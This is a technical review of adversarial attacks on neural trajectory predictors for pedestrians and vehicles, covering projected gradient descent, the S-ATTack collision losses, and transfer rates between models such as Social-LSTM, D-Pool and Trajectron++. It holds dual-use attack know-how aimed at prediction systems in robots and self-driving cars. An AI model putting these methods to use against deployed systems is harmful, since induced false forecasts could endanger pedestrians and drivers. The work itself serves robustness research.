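# Transfer of adversarial perturbations between neural trajectory predictors, and the weaknesses they share

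## How trajectory predictors work and what it means to attack one

A trajectory predictor takes the recent positions of people or vehicles and outputs their likely positions over the next few seconds. Delivery robots and self-driving cars need these forecasts to plan routes that keep clear of everyone nearby, and engineers use them to simulate crowds in buildings and streets. Since about 2016, most new predictors have been neural networks, which learn patterns of movement from recordings. As with neural networks that classify images, a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can make their output badly wrong. A change designed for one predictor often makes a different predictor fail as well.

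### The task, the recordings and the scores

In the usual pedestrian set-up, the predictor receives each person's last eight positions on the ground, 0.4 seconds apart, and outputs the next twelve. Researchers describe this as 3.2 seconds of observation and 4.8 seconds of forecast. *Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) used these numbers, and most later work has kept them. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020) introduced the main variant, the TrajNet++ benchmark, which has nine observed positions instead of eight. Most of these predictors receive the histories of everyone in the scene and forecast all the paths together.

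The positions come mainly from two collections of video. *You'll Never Walk Alone* (Pellegrini, Ess and colleagues, 2009) introduced the ETH recordings, which supply two sets of data, and the UCY recordings supply three more. The five sets are small, with 1,536 pedestrians in total according to *Social GAN* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2018). Researchers normally train on four sets and test on the fifth, then rotate. The model may still have trained on the location where it is tested, because the five sets cover only four scenes. Kothari and colleagues point out that if most people in a recording stand still or walk in a straight line, a model can score well without learning anything about how people react to each other. They therefore filled TrajNet++ mostly with scenes in which someone follows, avoids or walks alongside another person.

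Two scores measure accuracy. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and true positions, averaged over all predicted steps. If a forecast is off by 0.1 m at the first step, and the error grows by 0.1 m per step to 1.2 m at the twelfth, its ADE is 0.65 m. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone, which is 1.2 m in this example. Researchers often score models that output many possible futures more leniently. Gupta and colleagues draw 20 forecasts and score only the one closest to the truth. Kothari and colleagues prefer to draw three, because with 20 a model can score well by spreading its guesses evenly, whatever the input.

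The collision rate measures whether the predicted paths make sense together. In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) count a collision when one chosen person's predicted position comes within 0.2 m of a neighbour's predicted position at the same step. If that happens in 15 scenes out of 200, the collision rate is 7.5 per cent.

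Equally accurate predictors can have different collision rates. When Kothari and colleagues compared designs on simulated crowds, three of them had identical displacement errors (ADE 0.27 m, FDE 0.52 m) but predicted collisions in 6.4, 8.1 and 11.7 per cent of scenes.

### The models

The neural predictors differ mostly in how one person's forecast takes account of everyone else.

Social-LSTM, by Alahi and colleagues, runs one recurrent network per person. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step, the model lays a grid around the person, adds up the hidden states of the neighbours in each cell (called social pooling) and feeds the result into that person's network. D-Pool, by Kothari and colleagues, keeps the grid but fills each cell with the neighbour's velocity relative to the person.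 They reason that someone two metres ahead matters differently depending on whether that neighbour is walking away or coming closer.

*Social Attention* (Vemula, Muelling and Oh, 2017) dropped the local grid. Its model learns from data how to weight every other person in the crowd, near or far, and combines information about them using those weights. The paper's motivating example is a runner approaching from the far end of a long hallway. A person adjusts long before the runner would enter any local grid.

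Social-GAN, by Gupta and colleagues, trains two networks against each other. A generator proposes future paths, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, which pushes the generator towards paths that look like human walking and away from a bland average of several possibilities. (The "adversarial" training in the name has nothing to do with adversarial attacks.)

*Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) handles both vehicles and pedestrians. It represents the scene as a graph with an arrow from each road user to those it may influence, and uses recurrent networks to encode histories and interactions. For a car, it predicts control actions, such as acceleration and steering rate, and converts these into positions using a simple model of how a car moves, so that no forecast has a car sliding sideways.

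AgentFormer (Yuan, Weng and colleagues, 2021) is a transformer, a type of network in which any element of a sequence can draw directly on any other. It puts the positions of all agents at all times into a single sequence, so one person's position two seconds ago can directly inform the prediction of another person's future. It uses separate sets of weights for attention to an agent's own past and attention to other agents. AgentFormer and Trajectron++ are both still used as reference models, including in the benchmarking platform presented in *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025), which covers twelve datasets.

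Two much simpler models serve as points of comparison. In the social-force model, which Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, wrote down as equations of motion, each pedestrian accelerates as if under several forces:

acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity) / τ + repulsion from other people + repulsion from walls + attractions + random fluctuation

Here τ is the time a person takes to return to the preferred velocity, 0.5 seconds in their simulations, and the repulsion grows steeply as two people get close. The model thus has an explicit rule for avoiding others. Kothari and colleagues note that neural predictors, which have no such rule, are trained to minimize displacement error and must learn collision avoidance indirectly from the examples. In the comparison by Alahi and colleagues, a version of the social-force model had a higher average error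 than Social-LSTM (0.39 against 0.27), but their errors at the final position were nearly equal (0.60 and 0.61).

The constant-velocity model, which is simpler still, repeats the last observed step (the difference between the last two positions) twelve times. It ignores the rest of the history and everyone else in the scene, but *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) found it competitive with neural predictors.

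### Making a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the model fail. For a pedestrian with eight observed positions, it consists of sixteen numbers, one shift for each x and y coordinate. Saadatnejad and colleagues change one person's history at a time and leave the neighbours' histories unchanged.

Attackers define a "small" change by setting a limit, usually written ε. For images, the limit represents what a human eye would miss. Saadatnejad and colleagues allow no observed point to move by more than 0.2 m, because current methods for locating people from camera images are wrong by more than that on average. (Their procedure as written applies the limit to x and y separately, so a diagonal shift could reach 0.28 m.) A limit of this kind still lets the altered path jitter from step to step in ways that no real walker or driver would move.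 *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) addresses this for vehicles by generating the altered history through a model of vehicle motion, so that a car could drive it. The STEP platform offers both kinds of attack, one on positions and one on the controls that produce them.

The standard way to find a good perturbation within the limit is projected gradient descent. It works as follows:

1. Run the predictor on the current history and compute a measure of failure, for instance how close two predicted paths come.
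2. Compute the gradient of that measure with respect to the input, that is, how much the measure would change if each observed coordinate moved slightly.
3. Shift every coordinate a small step in the direction that makes the failure worse.
4. Cut any shift that exceeds the limit back to the limit, and start again.

Training a network uses the same calculus, but training changes the network's parameters and holds the data fixed, whereas the attack does the reverse. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one round is

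x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

where x is the input, L the failure measure, α the step size and Π the cutting-back.

The constant-velocity model is simple enough to attack by hand. Its forecast for step k is the last observed position plus k times the last observed displacement. The gradient with respect to the first six positions is therefore zero, and moving them doesn't change the forecast. Moving the last position 0.2 m to the left shifts the twelfth predicted position 13 × 0.2 = 2.6 m to the left. Moving the second-to-last position 0.2 m to the right adds another 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 m, so two shifts within the limit displace the final forecast by 5 m.

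The most effective shifts against neural predictors are not obvious in advance, and searching for them makes an attack much stronger. In tests by Saadatnejad and colleagues, D-Pool predicted collisions in 7.3 per cent of cases on unaltered histories. Random noise averaging almost 0.2 m per point raised that to 17.6 per cent. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent raised it to 88.0 per cent, with an average size of only 0.042 m.

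A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. On image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from many random points and found that it kept reaching similar levels of failure, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. Saadatnejad and colleagues start each search from the unaltered history and stop after at most 100 rounds, so a collision may still exist within the limit even when they find none.

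### Source, target and transfer

A white-box attack uses the model's parameters, which are needed to compute a gradient. A black-box attack works without them, either by feeding the model inputs and observing its outputs or by relying on transfer. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one model, the source model, and applies it to another, the target model. If the target fails too, the perturbation has transferred. An attacker who cannot see the target would use a surrogate as the source, which is their own model trained to do the same job.

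Usage varies a little. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review, reserves "black-box" for attackers who can observe the target's outputs, while Mądry and colleagues describe a transfer attacker who may know only the target's rough architecture and its training data. Researchers who study transfer usually have both models, so they can use transfer to test for weaknesses the models share, whether or not a real attacker could exploit them.

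Researchers first noticed transfer in image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network mislabel an image by changing its pixels almost imperceptibly. A fair share of the altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on entirely separate images. The researchers had expected the exact change to depend on how the original network was trained.

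Their figures for handwritten digits show how partial and uneven transfer can be. Images altered to defeat a network with two layers of 200 units caused errors on 20.3 per cent of cases in a network with layers of 100 units, while images altered to defeat the smaller network caused errors on 6.6 per cent of cases in the larger one. Random noise of greater size caused no errors in either network. The following year Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to the largely linear way such networks respond to their input.

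### What counts as failure when there is no label

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it flips the label. A trajectory predictor performs regression, so its outputs are numbers, and almost any change to the observed positions will shift them a little. A change in the output is therefore not enough to show that an attack succeeded, and evaluators have to decide how much change, or what kind, counts as failure.

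Altering a pedestrian's history can also change which forecast is correct. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after faint noise is added, but a pedestrian who really had drifted 0.2 m to the left might well have carried on to the left, and the altered forecast would then have been a good one. Saadatnejad and colleagues get round this by counting an attack as successful when the predictor forecasts a collision, which would be wrong for nearly any history because people hardly ever walk into each other. This definition also doesn't require knowledge of the true future, which an attacker working in real time does not have. The six predictors they attacked already forecast collisions in between 7.3 and 16.3 per cent of cases with unaltered inputs, so only the increase over that baseline can be attributed to the attack.

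Even with the definition fixed, the attacker must choose a quantity for the gradient to follow, because whether a collision occurred is a yes-or-no outcome and has no gradient. Saadatnejad and colleagues tried three on D-Pool. Shrinking the distances to all neighbours at all time steps produced collisions in 44.7 per cent of cases. Concentrating on the neighbour and time step that were already closest produced them in 84.8 per cent, and letting the procedure learn where to concentrate produced the 88.0 per cent given above. A low collision rate may therefore reflect a poorly chosen objective rather than a robust model.

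Work on vehicles mostly defines failure by prediction error. Cao and colleagues report that their attack raised general error measures by more than 50 per cent and planning-weighted measures by more than 37 per cent. They also ran simulations in which the attacked car left the road or hit another vehicle. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) also starts with prediction error, then examines how it leads to dangerous driving such as hard braking. More recent work has not settled on one standard. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives both ADE and FDE, because repeated-step attacks tend to concentrate error at the end of the path. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists causing collisions, amplifying prediction error and degrading the planned path as separate aims.

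These definitions can disagree about the same perturbation. If a model forecasts two people passing 0.45 m apart, and an altered history moves one forecast 0.3 m towards the other, the result is a collision by the 0.2 m rule, although the displacement error may barely change. If an altered history instead moves the forecast of someone walking alone by three metres, the error is large but nobody collides. A perturbation could therefore transfer between the same two models by one study's definition but not by another's.

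## Perturbations made for one pedestrian predictor and tested on others

The main evidence on transfer between pedestrian predictors comes from one attack, S-ATTack ("socially-attended attack"), which Saadatnejad and colleagues released as a preprint in 2021 and published in *Transportation Research Part C* in 2022. They attacked six neural predictors, then took four of them and tested the perturbations computed on each against the other three. Given the transferred perturbations, the predictors forecast collisions in about 69 per cent of cases on average, compared with about 10 per cent for unaltered histories. A hand-written physical model of walking forecast almost no collisions from the same altered histories.

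### How the attack measures closeness

S-ATTack alters the history of one person, the candidate, and the researchers take each person in a scene as the candidate in turn. With the nine observed positions of TrajNet++, the perturbation R is a table of nine rows and two columns. The predictor forecasts everyone's path from this partly altered scene, and the attack computes the distance between the candidate and each neighbour at each future step:

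d(j, t) = ‖ ŷ(j, t) − ŷ(1, t) ‖

Here ŷ(1, t) is the candidate's predicted position at step t, and ŷ(j, t) is the predicted position of neighbour j. The distances form a matrix D with a row for each neighbour and a column for each step. In a scene with six people, D has five rows and twelve columns, so it contains 60 distances. The attack succeeds when any of these distances drops below 0.2 m. This test is strict because two adults whose centres are 0.2 m apart would overlap.

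Both positions in the formula are outputs of the model. The neighbours' histories don't change, but their forecasts can, because the predictor takes everyone's history into account, including the altered one. If the candidate's forecast bends towards a neighbour, the neighbour's forecast may bend away. A small change in the perturbation therefore affects the distance in two ways:

change in d(j, t) = u · [ change in ŷ(j, t) − change in ŷ(1, t) ]

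where u is the unit vector pointing from the candidate's predicted position to the neighbour's. By following this gradient, the attack aims the candidate's forecast at the place where the neighbour's forecast ends up after moving.

The search uses the projected gradient descent described earlier and stops at the first collision. This keeps the perturbations small, but many of them may barely cause a collision even in the source model. If the source model forecasts two people passing 0.19 m apart, a target model whose forecasts differ by a few centimetres may show no collision.

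### Three ways to choose a collision point

Saadatnejad and colleagues tried three losses, that is, three ways of combining the 60 distances into a single number to minimize.

Their no-attention loss is the square root of the sum of all the squared distances:

L = ‖D‖ = √( Σ d(j, t)² )

They say it gives every neighbour the same attention, and object that a distant neighbour is unlikely to be in a collision. The squaring in fact gives distant neighbours more weight than near ones. The slope of L with respect to any one distance is that distance divided by L, so a neighbour 10 m away has ten times as much influence on the perturbation as one 1 m away. Much of the search therefore goes into moving the candidate's forecast towards people it cannot reach.

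The hard-attention loss keeps only the smallest entry in the matrix:

L = d(k, m) + λᵣ ‖R‖

where k and m are the neighbour and time step that are currently closest to a collision. The attack picks them afresh in every round. The added term penalizes large perturbations, with λᵣ set to 0.1.

The drawback is that the closest target may not be the easiest to reach. Suppose the constant-velocity model's forecast for the candidate passes 0.6 m from Anna, on the left, at step 3, and 1.0 m from Ben, on the right, at step 12. Moving the last observed position sideways shifts the forecast by 4 times as much at step 3 and 13 times as much at step 12. To bring the forecast within 0.2 m of Anna, the attacker must move the last position by 0.4 / 4 = 0.10 m. Ben is further away, but reaching him takes only 0.8 / 13 ≈ 0.06 m. Hard attention starts by moving the forecast towards Anna, which takes it further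 from Ben.

The soft-attention loss lets the search choose the target as it goes:

L = Σ w(j, t) · tanh d(j, t) + λᵣ ‖R‖ − λ_w ‖W‖

Each of the 60 distances has a nonnegative weight w(j, t), and the weights add up to 1. They start equal, and the search adjusts them together with the perturbation. The last term, with λ_w set to 0.5, rewards uneven weights, since the norm of W is about 0.13 when the weights are equal and 1 when a single entry has all the weight. By the end of the search, one neighbour at one time step has nearly all the weight.

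The tanh function reduces the influence of distant neighbours because it rises steeply near zero and then flattens. Its slope is about 0.79 at 0.5 m but only 0.01 at 3 m, so at equal weights a neighbour 3 m away has about an eightieth of the influence of one 0.5 m away.

On D-Pool, the model with the lowest collision rate before any attack, the losses performed as follows:

| What was done to the history | Cases with a forecast collision (%) | Average shift per point (m) |
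|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3 | 0 |
| Random noise | 17.6 | 0.199 |
| No-attention loss | 44.7 | 0.179 |
| Hard-attention loss | 84.8 | 0.041 |
| Soft-attention loss | 88.0 | 0.042 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a target at all. Going from no attention to hard attention nearly doubles the collision rate and cuts the average shift by more than three quarters. Soft attention was designed to find smaller perturbations than hard attention, and it does in one illustrated scene. On average, though, their perturbations are the same size to within a millimetre, and the measurable benefit of soft attention is a collision rate 3.2 percentage points higher. Soft attention may still need smaller shifts in the scenes where both succeed, if the extra scenes it solves are difficult ones that raise its average, but the published averages are not enough to determine this.

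### Results on the attacked models

The researchers used the soft-attention version for all their main results. Besides the four predictors already introduced, they ran white-box attacks on Social-STGCNN, which represents the people in a scene as a graph and processes it with convolutions, and PECNet, which first predicts where a person will end up and then fills in the path.

| Model | Collisions before attack (%) | Collisions after attack (%) | Average shift per point (m) |
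|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8 | 89.8 | 0.031 |
| Social Attention | 9.4 | 86.4 | 0.057 |
| Social-GAN | 13.9 | 85.0 | 0.034 |
| D-Pool | 7.3 | 88.0 | 0.042 |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3 | 59.1 | 0.11 |
| PECNet | 15.0 | 64.9 | 0.071 |

Every model's collision rate at least tripled, and Social-LSTM's rose more than elevenfold. The average shifts were well below the 0.2 m limit. Someone walking at 1.3 m/s covers 0.52 m between observations, so moving the last observed position 0.031 m to one side changes the apparent walking direction by about 3 degrees.

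The attack needed larger shifts against Social-STGCNN and PECNet than against the other four models, and still succeeded less often. This makes the two look more robust, but the comparison isn't fair because the data differed. The other four models used the TrajNet++ version of the pedestrian recordings. Social-STGCNN used the data preparation in its own code, and PECNet ran on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which was filmed from above and has eight observed positions instead of nine. Differences in how crowded the scenes are could account for some or all of the gap.

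In a separate experiment on fine-tuning as a defence, the researchers lowered the limit on the size of the shifts from 0.2 m to 0.03 m. The undefended D-Pool then forecast collisions in 37.3 per cent of cases, compared with 88 per cent at the larger limit. The shifts tend to be largest at the last few observed positions.

### Whether the models take account of other people

Rates near 90 per cent might suggest that these predictors ignore everyone except the person whose path they are forecasting. To check this, Saadatnejad and colleagues repeated the attack with a search that treated each neighbour's predicted path as fixed, which amounts to setting the change in ŷ(j, t) to zero in the formula above. The search then aimed the candidate's forecast at where the neighbour's forecast had been before the perturbation.

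The frozen attack failed on a scene where the normal attack had worked. In the model's actual output, the neighbour's predicted path had shifted, and the two paths no longer met. The researchers conclude that the models have a limited social understanding, which is enough to counteract a perturbation that doesn't account for it.

This is a single scene, with no collision rate. It shows that one person's forecast depends on another's history, since otherwise freezing the neighbours would have made no difference. It is weaker evidence that the model has learned to avoid collisions, because even if the candidate's altered path runs straight through a neighbour's old position, that neighbour's forecast only has to move 0.2 m in any direction for the collision to disappear.

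Another of their examples looks more like avoidance. After the candidate's history was altered, the forecast for one neighbour swerved away from the candidate and ran into a second neighbour, whose forecast had barely changed. The collision rates count only collisions that involve the candidate, so they somewhat understate how often an altered history leads to an impossible forecast.

These reactions make collisions harder to transfer. Each perturbation accounts for how the neighbours' forecasts move in the source model, but those forecasts may move differently in the target model, and the candidate's forecast must still hit one of them.

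### The transfer matrix

For the transfer test, the researchers computed perturbations on each source model and fed the same altered scenes to the other models. They included only the four predictors that use the TrajNet++ data, because the other two had been set up on data that didn't match. In the table below, each row is a target model and each of the last four columns is a source model. All figures are the percentage of cases with a forecast collision, and white-box results are in bold.

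| Target | Unaltered | Social-LSTM | Social Attention | Social-GAN | D-Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8 | **89.8** | 82.7 | 85.1 | 68.3 |
| Social Attention | 9.4 | 53.0 | **86.4** | 57.8 | 70.0 |
| Social-GAN | 13.9 | 40.8 | 59.7 | **85.0** | 84.1 |
| D-Pool | 7.3 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 55.6 | **88.0** |
| Social-force model | 0 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.60 |

On average, the four neural models forecast collisions in 9.6 per cent of cases on unaltered histories, 87.3 per cent under white-box perturbations, and 68.9 per cent across the twelve transfers between models. Transferred perturbations produce about three quarters of the increase that white-box perturbations do. The weakest transfer, from Social-LSTM to Social-GAN, still nearly triples Social-GAN's normal rate.

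A low collision rate on unaltered data does not protect a predictor from transferred perturbations. D-Pool has the lowest collision rate before the attack, yet transferred perturbations make it fail in 75 per cent of cases on average, compared with 62 per cent for Social-GAN, which has the highest rate before the attack.

Transfer rates vary widely between pairs of predictors and depend on the direction of transfer. Perturbations computed on Social-LSTM cause collisions in 88.4 per cent of cases on D-Pool but only 40.8 per cent on Social-GAN. Those computed on Social-GAN cause collisions in 85.1 per cent of cases on Social-LSTM but only 55.6 per cent on D-Pool, while transfer from D-Pool to Social-GAN reaches 84.1 per cent. Szegedy and colleagues had found the same kind of asymmetry in networks that classify handwritten digits.

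Similarity of design explains little of this pattern. Social-LSTM and D-Pool are the most alike of the four, because both pool the neighbours on a grid, and that fits the 88.4 per cent from Social-LSTM to D-Pool. But D-Pool is the least effective of the three sources against Social-LSTM, and its perturbations work better on Social-GAN, which has no grid. The size of the perturbations doesn't explain the pattern either, if they are the same ones as in the white-box test. Social-LSTM's are the smallest on average, and they do worst against Social-GAN but best against D-Pool.

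One possible reason for the lopsided transfer is that one model's weaknesses are a subset of another's. Suppose Social-GAN fails under one kind of altered history, while Social-LSTM fails under that kind and several others. Nearly every perturbation that defeats Social-GAN would then defeat Social-LSTM too, but an attack on Social-LSTM would often exploit a weakness that Social-GAN doesn't have. The matrix is compatible with this explanation but doesn't test it. A test would have to compare the perturbations themselves, for instance by checking whether those that transfer move different observed points from those that don't.

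### Why the social-force model held up

The social-force model, in the last row of the matrix, forecast no collisions on unaltered histories. On histories altered to defeat the neural models, it forecast collisions in 0.60 to 1.30 per cent of cases. The researchers had expected few collisions because the model has an explicit avoidance rule, which pushes two simulated people apart even if a misleading starting position or velocity has brought them close together.

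The social-force model predicts paths without a collision in about 99 per cent of the same cases, so the altered histories leave plenty of room for people to avoid each other. The collisions that the neural models predict elsewhere in the matrix are therefore errors, rather than correct forecasts for people who really are about to collide.

It is much weaker evidence that the social-force model is robust in general. The researchers never computed a perturbation on it, so its row contains only attacks transferred from models built very differently. A direct attack might do better, since the model's equations are smooth enough to have gradients. The score also measures only collisions, which the model has a rule for avoiding. An altered history could send its forecast metres off course while the collision rate stayed at zero. Saadatnejad and colleagues add that the robustness comes with lower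 accuracy, citing the comparison by Alahi and colleagues.

### How large were the transferred perturbations?

The preprint gives collision rates for the transfer test but no average size for the perturbations. Two details cast doubt on whether they were the same ones as in the white-box test, which averaged 0.03 to 0.06 m.

The paper illustrates transfer with a perturbation computed on D-Pool that also causes collisions in Social-LSTM and Social Attention. This perturbation averages 0.151 m per point, more than three and a half times D-Pool's white-box average of 0.042 m. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, which has no transfer test, Saadatnejad and colleagues illustrate the white-box attack with perturbations of 0.009 m on Social-LSTM, 0.028 m on Social Attention and 0.029 m on D-Pool. The transfer perturbation may be larger because the scene was difficult. The researchers may also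 have let the search run past the first collision, or changed other settings, to get perturbations that would transfer.

The 88.4 per cent from Social-LSTM to D-Pool is also surprising, because it is slightly higher than the 88.0 per cent from attacking D-Pool directly, and perturbations computed on D-Pool itself should have the advantage. If those from Social-LSTM really averaged 0.031 m, they matched the direct attack despite being a quarter smaller and aimed at a different network. This is possible, because the direct search can miss collisions that exist, but a simpler explanation would be that the perturbations were larger than 0.031 m.

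The meaning of a transfer result depends on the size of the perturbation. In the earlier example of a person walking at 1.3 m/s, moving only the last observed position 0.031 m to one side turns the apparent direction of walking by about 3 degrees and moves the end of a constant-velocity forecast by 0.4 m. A shift of 0.151 m turns the direction by 16 degrees and moves the end of the forecast by 2 m. If 3-degree turns computed on one network reliably cause collisions in another, the two must share some quite specific sensitivity. Transfer at 16 degrees could have a more ordinary explanation, because the history now shows someone turning towards a neighbour, and any model that continues the latest movement will predict a path in that direction.

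A constant-velocity row in the matrix would have helped to separate these possibilities. If a forecast that only repeats the last step had collided in, say, 60 per cent of the same cases, most of the transfer could come from the predictors' reliance on the last step. The social-force row is no substitute, because that model steers people apart whatever their last step was.

### What random noise rules out

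D-Pool's collision rate was 17.6 per cent in the noise test, compared with 55.6, 81.3 and 88.4 per cent under perturbations transferred from the other three models. Because of the size limit, the transferred perturbations cannot have been much larger than the noise, so the higher rates do not come simply from larger perturbations scrambling the input more. For D-Pool, the direction of the shifts matters far more than their size, and a direction that causes collisions in one model often does so in another.

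The researchers report results with noise for D-Pool only. Noise would be unlikely to produce results as high as the strongest transferred ones on the other models, such as 85.1 per cent on Social-LSTM. The 40.8 per cent on Social-GAN is harder to judge. Social-GAN forecasts collisions in 13.9 per cent of cases without interference, and if it is more sensitive to noise than D-Pool, noise alone could produce a fair part of the remaining 27 points.

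Random noise is also a weak baseline, because it pushes the forecast in an arbitrary direction and most directions don't lead to a neighbour. A stronger baseline would be a hand-made perturbation that turns the last observed step towards the nearest person without using any network. If this did nearly as well as the transferred perturbations, the source model would be contributing very little.

### Four closely related models

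All four predictors in the transfer test encode people's histories with recurrent networks. The researchers had to leave out Social-STGCNN and PECNet, the two models with a different basic design. It is therefore still unknown whether perturbations made for a recurrent predictor transfer to other types, even among models of that period.

The four models also learned from the same recordings, prepared and split into training and test data in the same way. A fair comparison of collision rates required this, but it means the models may share a weakness either because of how such networks work or because they all learned the same unreliable patterns from the data. Saadatnejad and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They suggest that the models are vulnerable because they have no built-in rule for avoiding collisions and because the training data leave many situations unexplored. Training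 the models on separate data, as Szegedy and colleagues did with image classifiers, would help distinguish the two explanations, but Saadatnejad and colleagues did not try this.

The matrix also has only one figure for each pair, so it doesn't show how much that figure would change if the models were trained again. Work on vehicle predictors suggests that it could change noticeably. Schumann and colleagues trained four such predictors nine times each, on different splits of the same data, and found that the accuracy of some of them varied widely. FJMP was more accurate than Wayformer on some splits and less accurate on others. They measured ordinary accuracy, not robustness, but transfer rates probably vary between training runs too. A gap as large as the one between 88.4 and 40.8 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training, but the gap between 57.8 and 59.7 per cent, for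 transfer between Social-GAN and Social Attention in the two directions, is too small to interpret.

The matrix provides fairly firm evidence that, among recurrent pedestrian predictors trained on the same data, an altered history that makes one model forecast a collision usually makes another forecast one too. The exact rates and the ranking of the pairs are much less certain.

### Newer pedestrian predictors

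The models in the matrix date from 2016 to 2020. Many pedestrian predictors since then have used transformers or diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random paths and removes the randomness step by step until plausible paths remain. There appears to be no published transfer test on pedestrian predictors of either type. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a 2025 review, describes the same gap for trajectory prediction in general. It observes that much of the research still assumes a white-box attacker, and it calls for more work on black-box attacks.

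In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) attacked some of the newer models directly. They ran projected gradient descent on four predictors trained on the ETH and UCY recordings: Trajectron++, the transformer AgentFormer, the diffusion model MID, and MemoNet, which uses a memory of earlier trajectories. The attacks on the unprotected models gave them a baseline for measuring how much a defence called smoothing helps. They counted a case as safe if the best of 20 forecasts stayed within 2 m of the true path on average. This criterion is much more forgiving than one based on forecast collisions, so their results can't be compared with the S-ATTack figures. They did not test one model's perturbations on another.

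*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024), whose lead researchers also led the work on S-ATTack, uses D-Pool and two newer models on TrajNet++: AutoBot, which is built from attention blocks like a transformer, and EqMotion, whose forecasts rotate with the scene. In one illustrated scene, an attack moved EqMotion's forecast by more than 2 m. The main experiments again concern smoothing and include no transfer matrix.

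Their results on unaltered data from this benchmark show little difference between D-Pool and the newer models in accuracy or in avoiding other people. The final displacement error was 1.14 m for both D-Pool and AutoBot, and 1.12 m for EqMotion. The predicted path ran into the path that a neighbour actually took in 9.4 per cent of cases for D-Pool, 8.8 per cent for AutoBot and 10.1 per cent for EqMotion. It is therefore plausible that the newer models share some of D-Pool's weaknesses, but models with equal errors can still fail on different inputs, and only a transfer test would show whether these do. The closest experiment is by Schumann and colleagues, who tried perturbations across recent attention-based models, but for vehicles.

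## Transfer between vehicle predictors and why the scores differ

Three studies have taken perturbations made for one vehicle predictor and tested them on others. They extend the evidence from pedestrian predictors because two of them include transformers. Their transfer scores range from 15.5 per cent to more than 77 per cent, partly because the studies define transfer differently.

### Three predictors in city traffic

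In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Qingzhao Zhang, Shengtuo Hu and colleagues attacked three predictors. FQA is a recurrent network that receives only positions. GRIP++ combines convolutions with a recurrent network and also receives each vehicle's heading. Trajectron++ adds physical quantities such as velocity to the inputs. It can also use a map, but the researchers tested transfer on the Apolloscape recordings, which don't include one.

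Apolloscape covers city driving, with two observations per second. The models receive six positions and predict the next six. The attack, a form of projected gradient descent, may move each observed position by up to 1 m, five times the limit in the pedestrian test. The researchers chose 1 m because a car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane can shift that far without leaving the lane.

The altered path's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration must also stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's averages. For Apolloscape, their supplement gives the resulting limit on forward acceleration or braking as 9.9 m/s². Cao and colleagues, who criticize this way of setting limits, put the maximum acceleration of a top sports car at about 10 m/s², so some altered histories may be hard to drive.

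The attack runs separately for each of six measures of error: ADE, FDE, and the average deviation of the forecast to the left, right, front and rear. The last four are signed, so a forecast 2 m too far to the left scores +2 m on the left measure and −2 m on the right one.

Transferred perturbations raised the target's error in 90.25 per cent of cases. An increase of a centimetre counts the same as one of five metres, so this figure measures how often perturbations transfer but not how much they increase the error. The rate is too high for the perturbations to be acting like random noise. Noise would push a forecast left about as often as right, so it would raise each directional measure only about half the time. Even if it always raised ADE and FDE, the overall rate would be about 67 per cent.

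For the amount of damage, the researchers calculated a percentage score for each pair of models:

| Target | Made on FQA | Made on GRIP++ | Made on Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 100% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | 100% | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | 100% |

The header of the printed table is ambiguous about which side is the target. The reading given here is the only one that fits the accompanying text, which describes FQA as the easiest model to transfer to and Trajectron++ as the hardest.

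The score depends heavily on the target model and hardly at all on the source. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues suggest that Trajectron++ is a hard target because it uses more features, so a perturbation made for a model with fewer features cannot fully reproduce the error. The attack recalculates features such as velocity from the altered positions, so the perturbation does change these inputs. But a search on FQA does not select for changes that would worsen Trajectron++'s predictions.

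This is plausible, but three models are too few to test it. The ranking also matches the models' accuracy on unaltered histories, where the ADE is 1.31 m for Trajectron++, 1.97 m for GRIP++ and 2.37 m for FQA. A better test would be to retrain Trajectron++ on positions alone and see whether it became an easier target. Trajectron++ is not robust in general, since attacking it directly raises its ADE to 7.11 m, more than five times its normal value and higher than FQA's 5.64 m under direct attack.

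### Two networks, with and without a map

Cao and colleagues tested transfer on all 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, another set of city recordings. They attacked AgentFormer, a transformer, and Trajectron++, which uses recurrent networks, and prepared versions of each with and without a map. The models receive four positions, half a second apart, and predict the next twelve.

Positions half a second apart are too sparse to show how hard a car is accelerating or turning, so the attack first reconstructs a denser path through them. It then searches over the car's acceleration and the path's curvature, and calculates the altered positions from these. A penalty keeps the new path within about 1 m of the original.

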